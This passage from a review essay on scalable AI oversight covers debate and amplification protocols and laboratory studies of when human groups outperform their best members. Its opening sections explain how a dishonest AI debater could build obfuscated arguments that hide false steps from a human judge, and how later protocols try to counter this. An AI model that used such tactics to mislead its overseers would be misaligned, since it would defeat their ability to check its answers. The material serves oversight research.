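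Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate by itself. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so a failure to find any proves little. Ordinary physics questions worried them more, because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the ones they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that sounds reasonable and would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument is likely to contain several false claims among many true ones.

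An honest argument can look just as long and fragile as a dishonest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If it would take at least 100 bad steps to make the argument fail, the same check would find one about 88 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments short enough to search, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many errors. If the debaters have only polynomial time, the set of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers.

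They expected amplification to have the same problem, because it also relies on a large tree of reasoning that no one checks in full. A deeper difficulty is that experts often know things for reasons they can't explain. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be 90 percent sure of a diagnosis, yet have no step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow in a reasonable time. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the doctor may have the right answer but be unable to demonstrate it.

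### Protocols for debaters with limited power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, so checking a legal contract might mean showing a person a few sentences, however long the contract is. They also allow for human judgements that vary randomly, and they formalised the main theorem for that case in Lean.

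In return, the debater has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then go through every step and find any flaw. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be far too long for the model to write, even if the model's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to explore one branch at a time again, and obfuscation would return.

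*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error.

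Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

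This protocol requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the conclusion. Without it, Bob could defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its steps. If the only sound arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol will reject the claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer kind of error. Alice must also be able to answer her own subquestions, and the number of subclaims in each round must stay small because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with that number. Stability is hard to define correctly, and the definition in an early version of the paper led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

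In that protocol, the honest Bob wins only on average over many questions, and his best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to dispute. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

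In the main example, Alice says that most papers on a subject support her claim, and Bob checks one of those papers at random. The table below extends this to 99 papers. The last column gives the average number of debates Bob needs before he catches a lie, assuming that a false claim about a paper depends on 99 further claims of the same kind, and so on for five levels.

| What Alice claims | Fewest false papers if she is wrong | Bob's chance of picking one | Debates needed at five levels |
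|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 41 | 46% | 51 |
| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 882 |
| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | about 310 million |
| All 99 are right, and all are necessary | 1 | 1% | about 9.5 billion |

Bob doesn't need skill to find a flaw in the first two kinds of argument, because random sampling will eventually turn one up. Sampling is hopeless for the last two. A mathematical proof belongs in the last row because every step is necessary. To check a proof by debate, either Bob must be able to find the bad step or Alice must write out the whole proof. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it uses no information about human judgement beyond the answers people give to its questions. A substantially better protocol would need some information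 about how those judgements are related.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether debate can rely on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. They replace the two debaters with a single model that has to prove its answer to a weak verifier. One version works if changing a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the result, because the verifier can then check a sample of them. Taking the majority answer from several people on each question might make more tasks robust in this way, but only if those people don't share the same mistakes. Another version works without this robustness if the source of the answers has a suitable algebraic structure. A database can be given such a structure, but it is hard to see why human judgement would have one.

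### Can people divide any problem?

The theorems on debate assume a problem that somebody already knows how to divide. Whether people can divide the problems that matter is a separate dispute, which began with amplification. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that some ideas may be too large for any one worker to understand. Christiano's plan at the time gave each worker about a day, because training would need a great many examples of their work. Yudkowsky imagined workers who arrive knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how a tree of them could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses advanced calculus.

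A large enough tree of workers could solve a problem that none of them understands by blindly carrying out the steps of a computer program. But the program would then determine the answer, and the workers' good intentions would have no influence on it, because people can't tell whether a plan is good if they don't understand it. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

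Yudkowsky also asked what would keep the model improving from round to round. The Go program AlphaGo learned by searching many moves ahead and then training on the results, which looks a lot like amplification, but the rules of Go always determined who had won. A model that only thinks for longer and then learns to imitate its own conclusions has no such outside check, and it will stop improving once further thinking no longer helps.

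Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a little time. He thought the two of them disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle the matter with experiments on simple tasks.

In 2022 John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued that people are generally bad at dividing problems, and that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people will have seen this. He accepted that some problems divide well, as assembly lines and competitive markets show. But a plan to make AI safe by dividing up the work has to divide every part of the problem, and every part of those parts. One part that people can't divide without missing something crucial is enough to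 ruin the result. If a plan had 50 subproblems and people had an independent 95 percent chance of dividing each one well, they would have only about an 8 percent chance of dividing all 50 well.

One objection to Wentworth was that large companies achieve things no individual could. He replied that a hundred people work a hundred times as many hours in a month as one person, so they get more done. The test for amplification is whether they could do as well if nobody were allowed to take on a large piece of the problem. This seems right, and it makes successful companies weak evidence for HCH, because their employees can spend years learning one subject.

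Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too quick to generalise from companies. According to economic theory, most waste in organisations comes from people having different interests. A manager may hide bad news to protect a budget, or claim credit for someone else's work. Copies of one person with a common goal would have no reason to do this, and a tree of them would also have practically unlimited free labour for coordination.

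Wentworth answered that people who want the same thing still have to find out who knows what and whose work was useful. Economists call this credit assignment and usually treat it as a problem of incentives, but he thought the missing information did at least as much harm. He had worked in small start-ups where people largely shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. A story from the same exchange supports him. During the pandemic, housemates who trusted each other completely spent hours each week negotiating who could do what. Things became much easier when they agreed that each would pay the house a fixed price for any infection risk they took.

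His other answer was about messages that are persuasive but false. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and reports instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing enough, each worker above passes it up, and this can happen even if everyone in the tree is honest. In a tree of a million workers, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers will occur about a hundred times, and the most persuasive versions will travel furthest.

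Wei Dai's argument seems to deal with selfishness. But Yudkowsky's workers fail because they can't understand the whole, and sharing a goal doesn't help with that. On credit assignment and persuasive messages, the two sides mostly offered analogies. Wei Dai reasonably asked how experience with human organisations could show what copies would do. Experiments that force people to work in small pieces, such as the relay programming described in a later section, are more direct evidence.

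### Matching the schemes to tasks

Amplification needs a task that can be split repeatedly until one worker can do each part, and one worker must be able to combine the answers. In the earlier example of a hundred-page design, a risk that arises from two chapters in combination is hard to find because someone has to think to ask about that pair. Thirty chapters make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

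In debate, the judge doesn't have to think of the right question. If one debater points out that chapter 4 assumes a backup system that chapter 19 removes, the judge only has to read the two passages. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the useful ones. They add that amplification could have the same advantage if a model were trained to ask the questions that best expose mistakes.

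Debate requires either a flaw that the opponent can find and demonstrate to the judge at some step, or an argument robust enough for random checks. A wrong calculation in the design meets this condition if the debaters can work through it, but a bad economic forecast may not. Two debaters can agree on every figure and still disagree about how much weight each deserves. If the weighting depends on an economist's long experience, the judge has no single step to check.

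## Laboratory experiments with human groups on single tasks

Much of the theory depends on whether a group can recognise a right answer when one member has it. Psychologists have tested this for decades by giving people one problem, usually for an hour or less, and comparing groups with people working alone. Groups do very well on puzzles where members can prove the answer to each other. On many other tasks they fall short of their best member, for several reasons.

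### Breaking a code together

Patrick Laughlin, one of the two psychologists behind the idea of demonstrability, found some of the clearest group successes with a code-breaking puzzle. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in random order, and solvers try to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose an equation and learn its answer in letters, then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right.

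Suppose a group asks for A + B and the answer is DD. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so a two-digit answer must begin with 1. D is therefore 1, and A + B is 11. If the group then guesses that A is 4 and learns that it isn't, it also knows that B isn't 7. Longer equations can reveal more. The ten digits add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters identifies the letters for 4 and 5 at once.

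Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave two of these puzzles to individuals and to groups of two to five. The experiment involved 760 students, according to *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006). Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials and proposed more complex equations than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

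This comparison is demanding because the best of three individuals on a puzzle was probably lucky as well as able, yet the groups still did better.

*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) reports a smaller experiment with 90 psychology students in Chicago, working as 30 individuals, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three. Everyone was stopped after ten trials, and those who had not succeeded by then were scored as needing 11. The groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average, while the best of three individuals needed 8.5. Pairs needed 8.9, the same as the best of two individuals. Ten groups are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the scores don't show how many trials those who failed would have needed.

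Part of the advantage seems to come from catching mistakes. Once someone knows that A + B is DD, asking for DD − B wastes a trial, because the answer has to be A. Sixty percent of individuals and 53 percent of pairs wasted a trial this way at least once, compared with 20 percent of the groups of three, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The groups of three also chose better equations. Each of their trials gave enough information to work out 1.6 letters on average, compared with 1.2 for the best individuals.

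A group also has more working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. One member can follow what a result implies for the letter A while another keeps track of which digits are still free. Wiley and Jensen had everyone write down their results, so members didn't have to remember them, but they still had to reason about them.

The reason a third person should matter so much is less clear. Wiley found in an earlier study that pairs often accepted each other's statements without question, and a third person may make that less likely. Groups of three did well if just one member was good at algebra, whereas pairs did well only if both were. But only four of the groups had exactly one such member, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

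### Logic puzzles and the pull of confidence

In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

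David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task in 1998 to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Nine percent of the individuals and 75 percent of the groups solved it. The success rate also rose in later experiments, from 9 to 50 percent in a 2007 study by Maciejovsky and Budescu and from 20 to 63 percent in a 2016 study by Mercier and colleagues.

Some of this gain comes from having more people. If 9 percent of students can solve the task alone, the nominal-group formula predicts that 38 percent of groups of five will contain a solver, and 43 percent of groups of six. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that, so discussion seems to have helped. But the 9 percent figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 32 individuals. If the true rate were 20 percent, the formula would predict a solver in 67 to 74 percent of groups, and discussion would have added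 very little.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) looks more closely at how the right answer spreads. One of its puzzles is this: Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is somebody married looking at somebody unmarried? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that it depends on Linda.

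Ninety-eight Swiss students tried this puzzle, first alone and then in groups of three to five, and the analysis covered 22 of the groups. Working alone, 22 percent of the students solved it. Eleven groups contained at least one of these solvers, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single solver had to persuade people who all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer although no member had it beforehand. Selecting among the members' first answers could have produced the right answer in at most half the groups, but 64 percent reached it through discussion.

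To test whether the solvers won because they sounded more confident, Trouche and colleagues gave people printed arguments from strangers, with no tone of voice or other sign of confidence. On short trick questions, people corrected 18 of 40 wrong answers after reading a sound argument, and abandoned none of 35 right answers after reading an unsound one. In an online experiment with the puzzle about Linda, 65 of 166 people gave up the usual wrong answer after reading one good argument. Those who had been surest of it were no less likely to change their minds. When the experimenters altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, only one person in 26 was persuaded by it.

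Confidence does matter in some cases, though. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did so when it was wrong. In a later study, Aramovich and Larson found that people who alone had the right answer often kept quiet if they were unsure of it.

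Some groups that contained a solver had failed the horse-trader problem, and this happened again when Trouche and colleagues tested 151 ten-year-olds. On two other arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a solver adopted the right answer, but on a version of the horse-trader problem only 8 of 13 did. Children who gave the usual wrong answer to it were about as confident (82 percent) as those who gave the right one (84 percent), so solvers may have found it hard to contradict them.

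Discussion can even make answers worse when nobody in the group has the concepts a problem requires. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan, one problem required 13-year-olds to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, which they hadn't learned to do. More of them gave the wrong answer after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children may have followed the better arguments, since a sensible argument can favour the wrong answer when people lack the right concepts. Weak overseers could face the same difficulty with a model that reasons using concepts they don't have.

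### How many correct members a group needs

Groups do much better when one correct member is enough for the group to get the answer right ("truth wins") than when two are needed ("truth-supported wins"). The table shows the difference for a group of five in which each member independently has a 30 percent chance of being right.

| Pattern | Correct members needed | Tasks it tends to fit | Chance that the group is right |
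|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | Algebra and logic puzzles | 83% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | Vocabulary and general knowledge | 47% |
| Majority wins | 3 | Matters of judgement | 16% |

The same group can follow different patterns for accepting an idea and for rejecting one. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four, and sets of four people working alone, to work out hidden rules from examples. The groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four individuals, as one would expect if a correct member needed support. But they were as good as the best individual at avoiding rules that contradicted the evidence. One member can stop such a mistake by pointing to an example that breaks the rule, but no number of fitting examples can prove a rule right.

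This also helps explain the code-breaking results, where a group can refute most bad guesses with arithmetic. In ScienceBlog's *groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, Laughlin attributes the groups' success to their ability to adopt correct answers, reject wrong ones and process information well.

A group can beat its best member on a long test without reasoning any better than its members do separately. Suppose three people each know a random 70 percent of the answers, and the group answers correctly whenever at least two of them know the answer. The group will score about 78 percent, although nobody has learned anything from the discussion. This matters for a well-known 1989 claim by Michaelsen, Watson and Black, who reported that experienced groups, working on relevant tasks for real rewards, outperformed both their individual members and any combination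 of their separate efforts. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* used computer simulations to argue that the groups were very unlikely to have outperformed every such combination, and that they had performed much like groups in ordinary laboratory experiments. Michaelsen and his colleagues disputed this in a reply.

### Ranking what to take from a crash

Survival exercises give groups a question with an expert answer that members can't prove. In one, people imagine that their small plane has crashed in northern Canada in winter, and rank 12 items by how much they would help them survive. Researchers score each ranking by how much it differs from an expert ranking. A member who knows from experience that survivors should stay where they are can tell the others so, but can't prove it.

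In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 146 Romanian students ranked the items alone and then in 48 groups of about three. On average, the groups scored 5.5 points below their best member, who typically scored about 21.5. The groups did about as well as their average member, so the typical group showed neither strong nor weak synergy. Results varied widely, and perhaps a fifth of the groups beat their best member.

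To help the groups, the researchers told some to discuss every item until all agreed, and others to find their most capable member and improve on that person's ranking. The remaining groups read a story about bees or ants and drew their own method from it. Groups that read how ants follow whichever ant has found food did best, but they still fell 3.7 points short of their best member.

Part of the shortfall is probably luck, because the best member is whoever scored highest on this one ranking and might not do so well again. But a group that could recognise expertise should at least have clearly beaten its average member. When nobody can prove a point, members may settle a disagreement by placing an item halfway between two positions, which pulls the group's ranking away from the expert's and towards everyone else's.

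Other groups have made better use of what their members know. Preston Bottger and Philip Yetton studied 400 people in 70 groups doing a similar exercise about a crash on the moon. Members thought the most talkative people had the most influence, but influence actually depended mainly on expertise. In *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, Bottger and Yetton studied 376 managers and business students in 80 groups. Training individuals before the group discussion raised both the members' knowledge and the groups' performance by 0.6 standard deviations.

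*When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports that telling groups how well each member has done also helps them find the expert. But they have to be free to use this knowledge, since groups did badly when the experimenters gave them this feedback and then put the worst member in charge of the decision. Having the worst member in charge did not by itself explain the harm, so the harm may have come from everyone knowing that the wrong person would decide.

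### Facts that only one member knows

In a survival exercise, one person may know more than the others. A group has more to gain when each member knows something different, but people often fail to mention what only they know.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. All three people know B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's, and no two people know the same ones. Each therefore sees four strengths in B and two in A. If they shared everything, they would see six in A and four in B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can tell from their own information that A is the better choice.

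Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the classic experiment in 1985, with groups of students choosing between candidates for student president. Groups usually chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but a worse one when there was a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. A later section covers experiments that used this task and the survival exercises with language models instead of people.

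This can happen even when nobody is selfish or lazy. In the hiring example, suppose each person remembers to mention a random half of what they know. A fact known to all three has an 87.5 percent chance of coming up, because any of them can raise it, while a fact known to one has a 50 percent chance. On average the group will hear 3.5 of B's four strengths and only three of A's six, so B will still look better. People may also pay less attention to facts that nobody else can confirm. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, suggests that people automatically adjust their view of a situation towards what their companions can see.

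A hidden profile thus gives a group an unusual chance of strong synergy, since no member could work out the right answer alone. The group misses this chance because members don't share what only they know, and adding able members won't help much if they too discuss only what everyone already knows.

### Waiting for a turn

People who brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than a nominal group, even after the experimenter removes the duplicates from the nominal group's list. This happens even though brainstorming shouldn't have any of the problems described above, since members don't have to agree on anything and their ideas add up.

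In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe compared several explanations for why people brainstorming in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Group members might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while they wait to speak. Waiting was the most important cause. People in separate rooms also produced far fewer ideas when they could speak only while nobody else was speaking. A person who has to wait may forget an idea, or spend so much effort remembering it that no new ones come.

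People solving the code-breaking puzzle also have to take turns speaking, but the listeners can usefully check what the speaker proposes. In brainstorming, a listener's main job is to think of more ideas, and listening makes that harder.

### Pairs with unequal eyesight

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) measured how much a weaker partner can help or harm a stronger one. Two people watched the same two brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

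The experimenters measured the sensitivity of each person and each pair, meaning how sharply their choices shifted to the correct display as the contrast grew. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similar ability were clearly more sensitive than their better member. Talking was necessary for this gain, since another 14 pairs who could see each other's choices but couldn't talk only matched their better member. Feedback wasn't necessary, because a further 11 pairs who could talk but never learned which answers were right still beat their better member.

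The results fit a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are. A person's confidence on a trial depends on the strength of what they saw, divided by how noisy their vision is. The pair adds the two confidences and goes with whichever display comes out ahead. If the partners' sensitivities are s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, the useful signal in the total is proportional to s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>. Each confidence contains one unit of random noise, and two independent units combine to √2. The model therefore predicts:

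*pair's sensitivity = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>) / √2*

Two equally sensitive partners should be about 41 percent more sensitive together than either is alone. A partner with poor eyesight adds as much noise as one with good eyesight but less signal, so once the weaker partner's sensitivity falls below about 41 percent of the stronger one's, the pair should do worse than the stronger partner alone. The last column below shows what the pair could achieve if it also knew how reliable each person was and gave the weaker partner's judgment less weight.

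| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger = 1) | Pair that adds confidences | Pair that also knows each member's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

To test this, Bahrami and colleagues ran another experiment with 11 pairs, secretly adding noise to one or both partners' displays. Based on the line they fitted to the results, two equally sensitive partners would have a joint sensitivity about 1.34 times that of the better member. If the weaker member had a fifth of the stronger one's sensitivity, the figure would be 0.86, close to the model's 0.85. Most pairs whose weaker member had less than 40 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than their better member.

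The last column of the table shows that the weaker partner's information still had some value in these cases, but the pairs lost out by giving it too much weight. Frith suggests that people assume their partner is much like them, so they take "fairly sure" to mean the same thing from both. When partners had to report their confidence on the experimenters' scale instead of talking, unequal pairs no longer lost anything, although equal pairs gained less.

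Confidence can also mislead two people of the same ability. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept trusting the more confident answer on questions where that answer tended to be wrong. On those questions, pairs did worse than one person alone.

### Twenty-six people and a large T

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025), people had to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow openings. The obvious first move, pushing the long end into the first opening, fails. People tried the puzzle alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26 (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024). Some groups could talk freely, while others had to stay silent and wear surgical masks and sunglasses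 so that they could communicate only by pulling on the object's handles.

The silent groups did worse than individuals. A few people began to pull, the object moved in the direction most of them favoured, and everyone else quickly joined in. This was in effect a majority vote, and the most popular answer to the puzzle was wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own ideas and chose the move they expected others to choose.

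The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that the groups that talked did about as well as an average individual and worse than the best one. The research paper is slightly more favourable, saying that these groups "marginally outperform individuals", as quoted in Marco Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Giancotti estimates from the paper's chart that about 75 percent of talking groups solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with 60 percent of individuals and 17 percent of silent groups.

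Even the favourable figure is far below what the members could have done separately. If 60 percent of people can solve the puzzle in that many attempts, at least one of six people working alone will almost always solve it. The talking groups were slower than the other solvers. They spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it, which helped them consider less obvious moves, but the researchers found that talking didn't significantly help them pick out a capable member and follow that person's lead.

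None of these experiments compared a group of people with a much stronger outsider. Wiley and Jensen's groups of three beat the best of three psychology students, but nobody tested them against a mathematician. The groups' gains were small enough that such an outsider might well have beaten them. By Bahrami's formula, a person one and a half times as sensitive as each of two equal partners would outperform the pair.

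Dreyer and colleagues came closest to that comparison by giving longhorn crazy ants a tiny version of the same puzzle. Single ants rarely solved it, groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it given enough tries. A large group is hard to turn once it is moving, so the T-shaped load slid along a wall until it reached an opening, although no ant understood the puzzle. People outperformed ants on average, and only the best ant groups did better than the worst human solvers.

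## Studies that compare groups across many tasks

Groups beat the best individuals at breaking codes, fell short of their best member in survival exercises, and produced fewer ideas than the same number of people brainstorming separately. Most of these experiments used a single task, and the tasks differed in many ways. Code-breaking, for example, has a provable answer, but it also involves arithmetic, regular feedback and a lot to keep in mind, so an experiment on that puzzle alone can't show which of these helped the group.

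Psychologists have tried to explain the conflict by sorting tasks into types, but their classifications don't agree. Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme puts crosswords and algebra problems together because both have a correct answer, while a 1999 scheme separates them because a crossword solver is often unsure which word fits a clue. For *The Task Space*, Xinlan Emily Hu, Duncan Watts and colleagues found 15 such classifications, including Steiner's. They also looked at 40 years of meta-analyses of team performance, which combine results from earlier studies. None used more than one classification, and some gave no information about the tasks at all.

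### Making one task more complex

An experimenter can avoid this problem by varying one property of a single task. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues did this in a 2021 experiment in which people assigned imaginary students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and rules restricted the choices, for example by keeping two students apart. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex but left it otherwise the same. People worked alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat.

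The Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* reports that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones. Efficiency here combines the quality of a solution with the time it took. The groups' solutions got worse as the task grew more complex, but their gains in speed outweighed this.

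A group can therefore show strong synergy in efficiency and still give a worse answer than its best member. Suppose the best individual scores 95 points in ten minutes and a group of three scores 90 in eight. The group earns 11.3 points a minute and the individual 9.5, but the individual's solution is better, and the group used 24 minutes of total working time compared with the individual's ten. An overseer with a deadline might prefer the group, but one who needs the most accurate verdict should prefer the individual.

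In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 85 people, mostly students, and found nearly the opposite. On simple versions, the groups, who talked over video, earned every available point, while individuals averaged 94 percent. On complex versions, the groups averaged 90 percent and individuals again 94, a difference that just missed statistical significance. One group member had to share a screen, so the others may have left that person to do most of the work. But only seven groups attempted each version, and the researchers counted their 21 members as separate results. This is too little evidence to overturn the earlier experiment, though it suggests that how people communicate can matter.

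### Twenty tasks in one experiment

To compare many tasks on the same terms, Hu and colleagues collected 102 tasks from published experiments and described each one by 24 features. Some features came from Steiner, such as whether it helps to split up the work. Others came from Laughlin and Ellis's work on demonstrability, such as whether people would accept a right answer once someone explained it. Online workers, 121 in total, rated the tasks on 23 of the features, with about 23 people judging each task, and the researchers coded the remaining feature themselves. Most ratings were yes or no, so a task's score on a feature was usually the share of raters who thought the feature applied.

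They then picked 20 varied tasks and built a simple, a medium and a complex version of each. Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone, and the rest formed 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. Each individual or group did five of the tasks at all three levels.

Group members never did the tasks alone, so the researchers compared each group with a nominal group drawn from people who had worked alone on the same version. A group showed weak synergy if it outscored a random person in the nominal group, and strong synergy if it outscored the best person.

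Groups beat a randomly chosen person on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best person on five. They beat a randomly chosen person in 93 percent of the combinations of task, complexity and group size, and the best person in 26 percent. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best person's to 60 percent better.

These results show how researchers studying different tasks could reach opposite conclusions. Someone who tested only word construction, where people make words from a set of letters, would have concluded that groups outperform their best members. Someone who tested only typing would have concluded that groups beat the average person but not the best. With only Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, or only a task of judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, they would have seen no advantage for groups.

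The dots result is a little surprising, because Bahrami's pairs did well on a similar visual task. But the pairs that gained most had about equally good eyesight, while here a group had to beat the best of three or six people, whose eyesight may have differed a good deal.

The new experiment also limits what we can conclude from the 2021 result, because it shows that complexity alone is a poor guide to whether a group will help. As before, groups assigning rooms improved relative to the average individual as the task became more complex, but this time they didn't beat the best individual. In Whac-a-Mole, however, groups did worse relative to both the average and the best individual as the game got harder. Perhaps a complicated set of rooms and rules is too much for one person to keep in mind, whereas a faster game mainly gives a group more to coordinate.

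### Which features predicted success

If the features matter, they should predict results on tasks the researchers haven't tried yet. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment in three waves of ten, five and five tasks. They fitted a statistical model to the first 15 tasks and used it to predict the results on the last five.

Each result was the group's score divided by the individual's, so 1 meant a tie. For comparisons with the best individual, the model's typical error was 0.28. A model that used McGrath's task types had a typical error of 0.37, no better than ignoring the task and guessing the average of the first 15. For comparisons with a random individual, the two models' typical errors were 0.58 and 0.77, respectively.

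The features clearly helped predict the results, but an error of 0.28 is large. If the model predicts that a group will score 10 percent more than its best member, the group could easily score 10 percent less. The test also included only five tasks, and another five might have been easier or harder to predict.

To find out which features mattered most, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Demonstrable correctness mattered most, accounting for about 20 percent of the model's error in the comparison with the best individual and about 15 percent in the other comparison. Creativity was second, at just over 10 percent in both. Groups did better on tasks that scored high on either feature. They also did better on tasks with parts that members could do separately, and worse when people couldn't be sure whether a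 solution was right, but these two features accounted for only about 5 percent each.

The creativity result seems to contradict the brainstorming experiments because the two kinds of study use different baselines. Brainstorming researchers usually compare a group's ideas with the combined list of a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working separately, whereas Hu and colleagues compared them with one person's list. When the task was to list ways to sort food into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately could produce up to three times as many as that individual if their ideas didn't overlap.

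Some of the strong synergy therefore probably came from having more people at work. Extra people are still useful to an overseer who wants a long list of possible flaws in a design, but the synergy is weaker evidence that a panel will be better than its best member at deciding whether one disputed flaw is real.

Whether a task was creative did not by itself determine whether groups beat the best individual. Raters considered both word construction and advertisement writing creative, and McGrath's scheme puts them in the same category, but groups beat the best individual only at word construction. Groups could easily confirm that "plank" was a word and move on, but they couldn't prove that a slogan would sell the product, and they got caught up in discussing whether their slogans were any good.

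Moral dilemmas were among the tasks on which groups did worst. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that people often expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because members bring different perspectives, but that combining those perspectives is inefficient and can lead to conflict. If she is right, people may be most inclined to set up a panel for the questions where it helps least.

The experiment can't show that demonstrability caused the groups' success. The researchers randomly assigned participants to tasks, but each task combined several features that they didn't vary separately. In word construction, for example, members can both check each other's answers and add words without consulting anyone. A direct test would give groups the same task with and without a way to check their answers.

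### People paired with AI

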